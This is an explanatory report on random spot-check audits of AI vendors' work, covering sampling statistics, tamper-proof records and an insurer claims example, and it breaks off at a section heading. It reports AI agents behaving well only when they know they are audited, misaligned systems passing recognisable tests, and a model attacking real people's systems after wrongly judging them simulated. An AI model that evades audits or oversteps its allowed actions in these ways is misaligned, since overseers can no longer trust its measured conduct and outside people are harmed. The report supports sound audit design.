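# Random spot-check audits of delegated AI work and what they can guarantee

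## Why clients check only a random share of AI work

In a spot-check audit, the person who ordered a large body of work re-examines a small, randomly chosen part of it and draws conclusions about the rest. Factories, accountants and weapons inspectors used such audits long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. They matter for AI because organisations now hand routine work to outside suppliers whose systems produce it faster than anyone can read it. Below, the *client* is the person or organisation that delegates the work and audits it, and the *vendor* is the outside supplier whose AI system does the work. The client cannot see the vendor's internal workings.

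In a recent Australian case, errors in delegated work got past both the contractor and the client. In December 2024 the country's employment department hired Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. The department published the 237-page final report on its website in July 2025. The report contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic works that do not exist, the Associated Press (2025) reported. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, counted up to 20 errors. The department raised the errors with Deloitte on 22 August, after a journalist had sent the department a list, according to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025)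 later released. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, a little over A$97,000.

The client had little chance of knowing how Deloitte had produced the faulty passages. It had agreed to one AI tool, for analysing computer code. Shortly before delivery, Deloitte's staff also used generative AI to shorten a court case summary and to complete and format citations, according to a Deloitte letter published by the Department of Finance (2025). Staff reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. Deloitte wrote that it had told the client the cause of the errors, but the client replied that no one had mentioned AI at any point. Deloitte (2025) later apologised and accepted that its people had not followed proper review and oversight processes. The department maintained that the substance of the report stood.

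A client that buys one long report from Deloitte is in the same position as one that delegates thousands of small tasks to an AI vendor, though Deloitte is not strictly an AI vendor. Each client receives a finished product and cannot tell from the text whether an expert wrote and checked a sentence or a language model wrote it and nobody read it. The same uncertainty underlies a dispute in New Zealand, where Wellington's mayor claimed in a radio interview that AI had written a significant amount of a $435,000 Deloitte report on council staffing, according to RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026). The known fault in that report is double-counting of staff and vacant posts. People make that mistake too, so the fault alone does not show whether a person or an AI made it.

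### The cost of checking everything

A client could in principle re-check every piece of work it receives, but checking often costs more than the work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and each comparison took over an hour. An hour of a professional's time costs much less than seven hours of it, but more than a model's output that costs a few dollars. The graders only ranked the pieces against each other, so an auditor who has to find every error may need longer.

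Clients can reduce the cost of checking by using AI, but it may still be expensive. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that checking AI-written articles with AI agents cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them. Those articles were deliberately false, so the ratio may be quite different for ordinary commercial work.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying it to widen. In its model, computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper. The cost of verification depends on the wages of scarce experts and on how long a decision's consequences take to appear, neither of which falls as fast. Checking some tasks then becomes uneconomic even where it is still technically possible, and firms have an incentive to use the output unchecked.

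The share of work that people check tends to shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece, describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 after it adopts AI, while the review team stays the same size. The reviewed share falls from 10% to 5%, but the insurer can still show a documented human review process. The example is hypothetical, but it is fair to complain that a percentage means little until someone has worked out what it can establish.

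### An example with numbers

The following chapters explain this through a single example, in which all figures are invented. An insurer, the client, sends its claims to an AI vendor, which decides whether to pay each claim and how much.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims processed each month | 10,000 |
| Vendor's price | $2 a claim |
| Cost of a re-check | $15 a claim |
| Claims re-checked each month | 200 (2%) |
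| Normal error rate | 1% |
| Cost of an ordinary error to the client | $100 |
| Vendor's saving from a shortcut | $1.20 a claim |
| Error rate under the shortcut | 5% |
| Share of wrong claims that the checker recognises | 80% |
| Severe errors | 1 claim in 100,000, costing $1 million |

A *shortcut* is a deliberate saving by the vendor that lowers quality, such as using a weaker model than the one it sold. The *checker* is the person or AI system that judges a re-checked claim. Its *sensitivity* is the chance that it recognises a wrong claim as wrong, here 80%. A *severe error* is a single wrong item that does far more damage than an ordinary error. At the rate in the table, one occurs about every ten months. Random checks work poorly against severe errors, for reasons that need their own chapter.

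Re-checking every claim would cost $150,000 a month, seven and a half times the vendor's $20,000 bill, and the corrections would save less than that. Each re-check costs $15. A claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a re-check has an 80% chance of catching the error, so each re-check saves the client an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $100, or 80 cents, in ordinary errors. Even if the vendor takes the shortcut, the average saving rises only to $4. Re-checking just 200 claims costs $3,000, which is also more than the corrections to those claims would save. If the audit is worth having, its value must come from what the client learns about the 9,800 claims that nobody re-checks, or from its effect on the vendor's conduct.

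### Why the draw has to be random

An *item* is one unit of delivered work that a checker can judge right or wrong, here one claim. The *population* is all the items the audit is meant to support a conclusion about. The client chooses the population, which is 10,000 claims if the question is about this month and 120,000 if it is about the year. The *error rate* is the share of items in the population that are wrong. The *audit rate* is the share that the client re-checks, and the *audit draw* is the random choice of which items to re-check.

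In a simple random draw, every claim has the same chance of selection, regardless of how hard it is, how suspicious it looks or how much care the vendor took over it. Only chance can then make the sample differ from the population, and the client can calculate how large chance differences are likely to be. If K of N claims are wrong and the client draws n of the N, the sample will contain nK/N wrong claims on average. With 100 wrong claims among 10,000 and a sample of 200, the average is two. Some months the sample will contain none and some months five, with probabilities that follow from the draw itself and require no assumption about the vendor.

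A hand-picked sample can't show how common errors are in the rest of the work. Suppose an experienced reviewer picks 200 odd-looking claims out of 10,000 and finds 20 of them wrong. The other 9,800 might contain no errors or a thousand. The result doesn't favour either answer, because the reviewer chose the 200 for being unlike the rest. Rudge searched the Deloitte report this way. He first noticed a book he had never heard of, attributed to a colleague whose field he knew. Expert suspicion is an excellent way to find errors and may well work better than a random draw, but it doesn't give an error rate for the pages the expert passed over. After the newspaper asked about four citations, Deloitte went through the whole document and found more inaccurate passages.

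Professional auditors also distinguish random selection from haphazard selection. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, gives the standard definitions in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*. Statistical sampling requires selecting items at random and using probability theory to evaluate the result. "Haphazard" sampling, in which the auditor picks items without a set method, does not count as statistical sampling, even if the auditor tries to be fair.

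A random sample leaves some doubt about the true error rate. The *upper bound* is the highest rate still compatible with the sample at a stated *confidence*. If 2 of the 200 claims prove wrong, the rate in the sample is 1%, but at 95% confidence the upper bound for the month is about 3.1%, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. The 95% describes the procedure. A client who calculated the bound this way every month would set it below the true error rate in at most about one month in twenty. Auditors often read it more loosely. The FRC describes 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the balance under test is free of material misstatement. That is a claim about one particular set of accounts, and the sample alone can't support it. Auditors usually combine samples with other evidence. The seven large firms in the review generally wanted 90–95% confidence from all sources together where the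 risk was significant, and accepted 33–50% where it was low.

The *detection probability* is a narrower measure, the chance that the audit finds at least one of the errors present. With 100 wrong claims in the month and 200 re-checks, it is about 87% for a perfect checker and about 80% for one who recognises four errors in five. These figures are less reassuring than they sound, because finding one error leaves nearly all the others in place.

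### Origins of the method

The mathematics of spot checks comes from factory inspection. In the 1920s engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, including Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, worked out how many parts an inspector should test before accepting or rejecting a whole batch, a practice known as acceptance sampling. It suited goods that were too numerous to test individually or that, like ammunition, were destroyed by testing. Financial auditors took up sampling for a similar reason, and the FRC observes that testing a whole population is rarely practical. Most of the firms it reviewed base their methods on a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency must also allow for concealment, because a state that diverts nuclear material will try to hide the fact. They measure a random selection of the material the state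 has declared and plan their visits around a detection probability. A client checking AI work is somewhere between the factory inspector and the nuclear inspector, because an AI vendor may have a motive to hide faults.

### Measuring and deterring

An audit of AI work can measure the error rate, so the client knows the quality of the work it is buying. It can also deter shortcuts by exposing the vendor to a *penalty*, which is whatever the vendor loses when an audit finds a fault, whether payment, other money or future business.

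Measurement works even if the vendor does not know about the audit, and it counts honest mistakes as well as deliberate shortcuts. It needs enough re-checks to bring the upper bound down to a useful level, and it gives a result only after the vendor has delivered the work. Deterrence works only if the vendor knows about the audit before doing the work and believes that it will happen. The sample can be small if the penalty is large enough, but no penalty will remove mistakes that the vendor does not know it is making.

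In the claims example, the shortcut is worth $12,000 a month to the vendor and costs the client an extra $40,000 in ordinary errors. In a sample of 200, the checker would recognise an average of 1.6 errors from an honest month and 8 from a month with the shortcut. A client that audits only to measure errors will probably notice the difference, but only after the bad month. A client whose audits deter the shortcut will keep seeing about 1.6 errors a month and may start to doubt that the audits are worth $3,000. Deterrence therefore also requires a *commitment to audit*, a binding promise to keep auditing at a stated rate even when the client would rather save the money.

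Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, uses a single audit for both jobs. Since January 2026, private companies using AI have reviewed requests for certain procedures in six states under a pilot programme called WISeR. A company earns a share of the spending it averts by refusing requests, so it can profit from refusing too many. To counter this, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, said in its request for applications that it would audit whether the companies' decisions follow its coverage rules. A high rate of improper decisions lowers a company's quality score and therefore its pay, and can lead to corrective action. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* repeats the promise of regular audits and adds that poor performers may lose their place in the programme. It gives no audit rate, however, so a company cannot use it to work out how likely any one decision is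 to be reviewed.

CMS learned of some of the programme's early problems through complaints. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the agency wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing decision letters and other failures. One letter, which followed several complaints from healthcare providers, questioned a company's pattern of denials. The letters do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. Nor can complaints provide an error rate, because doctors have much more reason to protest a wrongful refusal than a wrongful approval. To learn how common each error is, the agency would have to sample at random from all decisions, including those nobody complained about.

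## Fixing the record and drawing the sample

To sample from all the decisions in its pilot programme, CMS would need a list of them. Any client needs such a list. Before drawing the sample, the client must also decide what counts as an item and what counts as an error, then obtain a complete record of the work and fix it so that nobody can alter it. The draw comes last, because anyone who settles one of these matters afterwards can influence the result, even unintentionally.

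### Choosing the item

In the claims example an item is one claim, but the insurer could instead count every field on the claim form. If the form has 20 fields and a wrong claim usually contains one wrong field, a month with 1% of claims wrong has about 0.05% of fields wrong. Both figures are correct, but a vendor would prefer to advertise the lower one. The choice of item matters even more for an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong and one wrong step spoils the task, about 33% of 40-step tasks fail.

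The item should usually be the unit in which the client suffers the loss. The insurer loses money when it wrongly pays or refuses a claim, so the claim is a sensible choice. Single fields suit a data-entry job in which people use each field separately. Whole tasks suit an agent whose intermediate steps don't matter to anyone, although they take longer to re-check. Small items tend to go wrong in groups, so a sample of a given size provides less evidence.

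Financial auditors sometimes treat each unit of money as a separate item to sample. In monetary unit sampling, which the FRC describes, a £5,000 invoice is about a hundred times as likely to be selected as a £50 one. The method suits a client who wants to know how much money the errors involve rather than how many decisions are wrong.

The vendor should not be able to change the number of items at will. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), a study of random audits of AI agents, points out that an agent can dilute its measured error rate by adding harmless actions. One forbidden action is 10% of a ten-action task, but only 1% if the task is padded to a hundred actions. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the rate per action by the average number of actions per task. Both cases then come to one forbidden action per task, so padding no longer lowers the measured rate.

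### Defining an error

The insurer might call a claim wrong if the vendor paid for something the policy excludes, refused something it covers, or set the amount wrong by more than $10. The checker can then mark each claim right or wrong. Auditors call this attribute testing, and the FRC gives the example of testing whether transactions carry the correct rate of VAT. Such a test doesn't measure the money at stake, so the insurer also needs a written severity scale that separates, say, a $20 overpayment from a refusal that leaves a patient without surgery.

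Suppose the insurer leaves the definition of an error until later, and the checker finds two clear errors and two doubtful ones among 200 claims. If only the clear ones count, the sample's error rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 3.1%. If all four count, the figures are 2% and about 4.5%. Whoever rules on the doubtful claims can then choose between the two results, and will often know which one triggers a penalty.

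Researchers guard against the same temptation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in use. They set the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour in advance and applied the same instructions to real conversations after release. A client can also set its definition before each month's audit. If the audit exposes a gap, the client can correct the definition for the next month's claims.

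### A complete record that nobody can change

A sample can't include an item that is missing from the list it is drawn from. Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 claims are wrong, and the vendor leaves 50 of those off the list it gives the insurer. The insurer then samples from 9,950 claims with 50 errors. Even if it re-checked every listed claim without making a mistake, it would put the error rate near 0.5% instead of 1%.

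The insurer can prevent this by numbering the claims itself as it sends them out and comparing its numbers with the vendor's list. Software can compare all 10,000 at almost no cost. Financial auditors do a similar test before they rely on a report that the audited company produced. In the FRC's example, they check that supplier invoices appear in the company's report of what it owes. The test has to start from an outside source, because missing items can't be found by looking at the list alone.

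An agent that sends emails or moves money creates items that the client never numbered. The email server's or payment system's log is then a better record than the vendor's own report, provided the vendor can't write to that log.

Clients sometimes leave items out deliberately, and their conclusions then cover only the items that remain. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but excluded some kinds of traffic, including business customers' traffic and conversations with attached files, so they describe their rates as most representative of the traffic left after filtering.

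Even a complete list needs protection from later changes. If the vendor learns that claim 4,817 is in the sample and can still edit its files, it can correct that claim before the checker opens it. Doing this for every sampled claim would remove the two errors that a sample contains on average and leave the other 98 uncorrected.

A cryptographic hash makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. It is designed so that changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string, and finding a second file with the same string is infeasible. At the end of the month, the vendor computes a hash for each claim file and sends the insurer the list. The insurer later requests 200 of the files, recomputes their hashes and compares them with the list. The vendor can still correct mistakes, but only by adding a dated entry beside the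 original.

The comparison shows only that a file has not changed since the vendor hashed it, so it can't detect a log that was already false. If the insurer holds its own copy of every decision, the vendor can't swap anything, and the hashes mainly protect the vendor against a client editing those copies. Hashes matter most for material that stays with the vendor, such as logs of which model handled each claim.

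The client also needs a rule for files that the vendor can't produce. If the vendor has lost the files for the two wrong claims and the checker skips them, the sample becomes 198 claims with no errors, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5% instead of 3.1%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that anything the audited party controls should be able to move the result in only one direction. For the insurer, this means counting a missing file as an error.

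### Drawing only when the work is final

The insurer uses a random number generator to pick 200 of the numbers from 1 to 10,000. The insurer keeps the seed, which is the generator's starting value, so that the vendor can repeat the draw and confirm that the claims weren't hand-picked. The insurer must also use the first sample it draws, because drawing again whenever a sample looks too clean will overstate the error rate.

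Anyone who has the seed and the method can compute the draw, so the insurer should generate the seed only after it has fixed the record. A predictable rule such as "every fiftieth claim, starting with the first" lets anyone who knows it work out the sample from the beginning. Election auditors follow the same order in risk-limiting audits, which compare a random sample of ballots with the announced result. Zhu and colleagues note that the ballots are already fixed when the sampling starts.

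A draw made after the work is final can't influence that work. But some audits have to start earlier, because the checker needs information that nobody keeps afterwards or the client wants to approve a risky action before the agent takes it. The draw can then leak while the agent is still working. The client can at least prove that it did not alter the draw. Zhu and colleagues, for example, computed a hash of their complete audit schedule before the first of 4,000 live test runs.

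### How a leak biases the audit

The damage from a leak follows from a short calculation. Let *e* be the audit rate, *m1* the error rate in audited work and *m0* the error rate in unaudited work. The true error rate is the weighted average of the two:

true rate = *e* × *m1* + (1 − *e*) × *m0*

The checker sees only audited items, so the audit's estimate is *m1* on average. Subtracting it from the true rate gives the amount by which the audit understates errors:

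bias = (1 − *e*) × (*m0* − *m1*)

If the vendor learns nothing about the draw before the work is final, *m0* and *m1* are equal on average and the bias is zero. Even a vendor that takes the shortcut on every claim will have the same 5% error rate in audited and unaudited claims, so the sample will reflect it.

Suppose the vendor learns in advance which 200 claims the insurer will re-check. It does honest work on those, with 1% errors, and takes the shortcut on the other 9,800, with 5%. The true error rate is 4.92%, and the audit understates it by 3.92 percentage points. The upper bound from a typical sample is still 3.1%, well below the true rate. The vendor keeps $11,760 of the $12,000 that the shortcut is worth.

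Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the extreme case in a simulation with an audit rate of 20%. They built an artificial agent, told it which runs the audit would cover, and had it break the rules only in the others. It committed violations in 79.2% of 500 runs, but the audit estimated a violation rate of 0.0%, with an upper bound of 6.1%. The formula predicts a bias of 0.8 × (1 − 0), or 80 percentage points, close to the observed 79.2. The simulation illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about how real models behave.

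They also tested a real model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, on 560 combinations of an office task and a planted instruction to do something forbidden. The instruction told the model to hold back if it saw an audit notice. The model committed the violation in 22.1% of cases without a notice and 14.6% with one. With that gap of 7.5 percentage points, an audit of 20% of cases would understate the true rate by 6 points. When the instruction did not mention the notice, violations were also lower with a notice, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment therefore shows that a model can follow an instruction to behave better under audit, but not that models do so without being told. Also, gpt-4.1-mini is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

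When a client suspects a leak, checking more items reduces the bias slowly and makes the audit look more precise than it is. The table applies the 0.075 gap to three audit rates and adds Zhu and colleagues' estimates of how soon the upper bound falls below the true rate.

| Audit rate | Bias, in percentage points | Tasks before the upper bound is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 | about 4,900 |
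| 20% | 6.0 | about 1,600 |
| 50% | 3.75 | about 1,500 |

With few re-checks, the margin between the estimate and the upper bound is wide enough to cover the bias. More re-checks narrow the margin faster than they reduce the bias, so the bound drops below the true rate sooner. If an agent always knows about the audit and fully exploits it, the client would have to check 90% of the agent's work to reduce the bias to 10 percentage points.

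The client can't detect the problem from the audited items either, because they look the same whether the unaudited work is equally good or much worse. If the client can guarantee from the design of the audit that a leak changes the error rate by no more than *d*, it can add (1 − *e*) × *d* to its upper bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only audited items can improve on this correction. The correction is large relative to the error rate when errors are rare. In the claims example, a guarantee of 5 percentage points would add 4.9 points to the upper bound, nearly five times the normal error rate.

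### Disguised test tasks

A client can also test a vendor by mixing in tasks whose answers the client already knows, disguised as ordinary work. An insurer might slip 50 invented claims into each month's batch. It would save the $15 re-check and could include rare situations, but it would have to write claims that look genuine. The bias can be worse than with a leaked draw because the sample contains no real work. If the vendor makes fewer errors on test tasks, the client understates the error rate by the full *m0* − *m1*.

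*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses hidden tests as a game in which a client decides whether to deploy an AI system. The system either shares the client's aims or is misaligned, and it can act well or badly on each task. A misaligned system gains an amount *R* by acting badly on a real task and loses 1 by acting well on it. Its conduct in a test affects its payoff only because the client may refuse to deploy it, in which case it gets nothing. If it can recognise the tests, it acts well in all of them and badly afterwards, which makes the tests worthless.

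The result changes if the client can make tests and real work look identical and erase the system's memory between tasks. The system must then act well with the same probability in both. If *R* = 1 and the client deploys the system only if it acts well in every test, a misaligned system facing one test does best by acting well 25% of the time, so it passes 25% of the time. With five tests, it does best by acting well about 42% of the time, and it passes all five only 1.3% of the time. The client can bring that chance as close to zero as it likes by adding more tests.

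A system with more to gain from deployment will behave better to get it. At *R* = 9, it would act well on up to 90% of tasks rather than be left out. The client can exploit this fully only if it commits in advance to the number of tests and the deployment rule.

The assumption about memory fits an AI model better than it fits a vendor. A model can start each task afresh, but the firm that runs it keeps logs and can search them later for invented claims. For a system that remembers, Chen and colleagues propose a random number of tests. This works only with a binding commitment, because the client must sometimes deploy the system without any test. Sampling finished work creates the same uncertainty without disguised tests, because every claim is real and the insurer chooses which ones to check only after the work is done.

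Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes that it might be in an evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because the model might consider the possibility just as often during real work.

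*EvalDetectBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring recognition by asking 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the four open-source models rated the one from a test as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For an audit, the important question is whether a model works differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's assessment linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for publishing little about the direction or size of the effect. Without knowing both, auditors can't use the 43% figure to correct an error rate.

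Developers can make tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes running the model inside the software it uses in real work, and adding a test question to the end of a genuine conversation. But some suspicion comes from the task itself, and a more realistic setting won't remove it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports an encouraging result. In most of the safety tests, the model mentioned being in a test about as often as it did in ordinary use. The exception was a set of attempts to talk the model out of its rules, where the developer expected more suspicion. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it would miss unspoken suspicion.

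Williams and colleagues used real conversations instead of invented tasks. They took a uniform random sample, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. This method correctly predicted the direction of change for 92% of the comparable categories of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Signs that the model suspected a test were about as common as in real use and far rarer than in traditional tests.

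Forecasts based on replays can be badly wrong. In one case, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system. An insurer that samples delivered claims doesn't have this problem, because it checks what the vendor produced.

Models can also mistake real work for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in later reconstructions the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If a client sends many invented claims, the vendor's model may start to treat odd but genuine ones as invented too.

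Test tasks remain useful when there is no suitable real work to sample, such as when a client wants to try out a vendor before hiring it or see how it handles a situation too rare to turn up in a monthly sample. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that when models react to being tested, evaluators should draw narrower conclusions from the results. An insurer whose vendor handled all 50 invented claims correctly could report that result, but could not infer from it the error rate on the month's real claims.

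## How many items to re-check

How many of the month's real claims the insurer needs to re-check depends mainly on the error rate it wants to rule out and how sure it wants to be. The number of claims the vendor processed matters much less. The calculations below assume that the checker recognises every wrong claim and never marks a correct one as wrong. They also assume that the insurer sets the sample size beforehand and looks at the results once, because repeated looks need different formulas.

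### Samples without errors

Suppose a share *p* of the vendor's claims is wrong. A claim drawn at random is then right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent draws all produce right claims with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the insurer wants a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the chance of finding none must be 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

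*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, which the insurer rounds up to 299.

| Error rate | Re-checks for a 95% chance of finding an error | Cost at $15 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $435 |
| 5% | 59 | $885 |
| 1% | 299 | $4,485 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $44,925 |

Finding an error takes about ten times as many re-checks when the error rate is ten times lower. The insurer's 200 re-checks are plenty to find a wrong claim if the vendor takes the shortcut, which makes 5% of claims wrong. But one wrong claim is only weak evidence of the shortcut, since a sample from an honest month contains two on average.

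The same equation gives the upper bound when the insurer re-checks *n* claims and finds nothing wrong. Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 1.49% for 200 claims. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is easy to work out mentally. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 1.5% for 200 claims, and even for 20 claims it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%.

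Doctors have used the rule to temper claims about new operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bound for such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature to recommend a technique based on any single series.

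A client that accepts less confidence can re-check fewer items. To rule out a 1% error rate, it needs 459 clean re-checks at 99% confidence, 230 at 90%, 120 at 70% and 69 at 50%. Auditors can accept a lower confidence level when they have evidence from other procedures, but in its review of audit files, the FRC found teams that had overestimated that evidence and so tested too few items to reach a conclusion. An insurer would make the same mistake if it cut its sample because the vendor reports good results from internal quality checks that the insurer can't see.

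Published tables don't all use the same convention. Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives an upper limit of 1.8% for 200 cases without an event because it uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%. Both conventions are correct, but a client comparing two vendors should use the same one for both.

Some statisticians object to the rule of three because it ignores what the client knew before drawing the sample. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. The paper instead starts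 from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. This prior has an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After updating the prior with the 167 patients who had no reaction, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

They also show that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in another calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, which understated her risk, since an informed average estimate put it at 5.3%.

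This is a good reason for the insurer not to use the upper bound as a forecast. If 200 checked claims contain no errors, budgeting for 150 wrong claims in the month will probably overstate the losses. Using a prior to judge the vendor's honesty is riskier, because the prior would rest on the vendor's past performance, which is no longer relevant if the vendor has quietly switched to a weaker model. The insurer would be assuming part of what it wants the audit to test.

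### Small populations

The formula treats the draws as independent, but the insurer never draws the same claim twice. Each right claim it removes leaves the wrong ones slightly more concentrated among the rest. If *K* of the *N* claims are wrong, the exact probability that a sample of *n* contains none of them is

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The top line counts the samples made up entirely of right claims, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. This is the zero-error case of the *hypergeometric distribution*, which describes draws without replacement. The table shows how many re-checks the exact formula requires for a 95% chance of finding an error when 1% of items are wrong.

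| Items in the population | Wrong items | Re-checks needed | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95% |
| 500 | 5 | 225 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 | 0.3% |

The simple formula requires 299 in every row, so it always overestimates how many items to check. The excess is only five re-checks for the insurer's 10,000 claims, but it starts to matter when the sample is more than about a tenth of the population. If only one item is wrong, sampling saves little work, because a client that wants a 95% chance of finding it has to check 95% of the items.

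### Why a percentage is no guarantee

If a contract promises to "re-check 2% of all items", the protection it gives depends on how many items there are. Suppose again that 1% of them are wrong.

| Items in the population | Re-checks at 2% | Chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | almost 100% |

The 2% rule is nearly useless for the smallest population. For the largest, it requires far more re-checks than the 298 the client needs to find an error, although the extra re-checks give a more precise estimate of the error rate.

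tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, an essay on reviewing the work of AI agents, makes a similar point with sample sizes from industrial inspection tables: 50 items from a batch of 500, but only 125 from a batch of 3,200. It then concludes that flat percentages over-inspect small batches and under-inspect large ones. Its own figures point the other way, since a flat 10% would take 320 items from the larger batch.

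In the claims example, 148 of the month's claims, or about 1.5%, must be wrong before a sample of 200 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong claim. If only 50 are wrong, the chance is 64%.

The number of re-checks also limits what the insurer can conclude about individual parts of the month's work. Suppose the vendor uses ten separate AI workflows, each handling 1,000 claims for one type of treatment. The essay recommends judging such workflows separately, because an error rate belongs to a particular process. A 2% sample of all the claims contains about 20 from each workflow. If 1% of a workflow's claims have errors, there is only an 18% chance that its 20 sampled claims include one. To raise that chance to 95% for each workflow, the insurer would have to re-check 258 claims from each, or 2,580 in all. A sample of 200 therefore supports a much weaker conclusion about any single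 workflow than about the month as a whole.

### Samples that contain errors

At the normal error rate of 1%, a sample of 299 claims has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, so the insurer needs an upper bound on the error rate that also works when it finds errors. The usual choice is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If *x* of the *n* sampled claims are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which the chance of finding *x* or fewer errors in a sample of *n* claims would be exactly 5%.

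For two errors in 200, the insurer looks for the error rate at which the probabilities of finding none, one or two errors add up to 5%. That rate is about 3.1%, where the three probabilities are about 0.18%, 1.15% and 3.67%. At higher rates, finding two or fewer errors would be even less likely. When *x* is zero, only the first probability remains, and the calculation reduces to the zero-error formula.

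| Errors in a sample of 200 | Error rate in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 8.3% |

Online calculators such as StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals* solve the equation, but they often default to a two-sided interval. For two errors in 200, that gives an upper limit of 3.6% instead of the one-sided 3.1%. To get the one-sided bound, the user sets the upper tail to 5%.

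A small sample that contains errors cannot rule out a high error rate. A worked example in Quality Magazine uses a sample of 13 parts in a test meant to hold failures to 4%. If one part fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 31.6%, and if two fail, it is 41.0%. According to the article, people who use such tests often overestimate how well the tests protect the customer.

More re-checks narrow the range, but with diminishing returns. If the insurer finds 8 errors in 800 claims, the rate in the sample is again 1% and the upper bound is 1.8%. Re-checking four times as many claims reduces the gap between the estimate and the bound from 2.1 percentage points to 0.8. Confirming that a vendor's error rate is low is also expensive. If the true rate is 1% and the insurer wants an 80% chance of getting an upper bound below 2%, it has to re-check about 900 claims, which costs about $13,500,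 or two-thirds of the vendor's monthly bill.

### Accepting or rejecting a month's work

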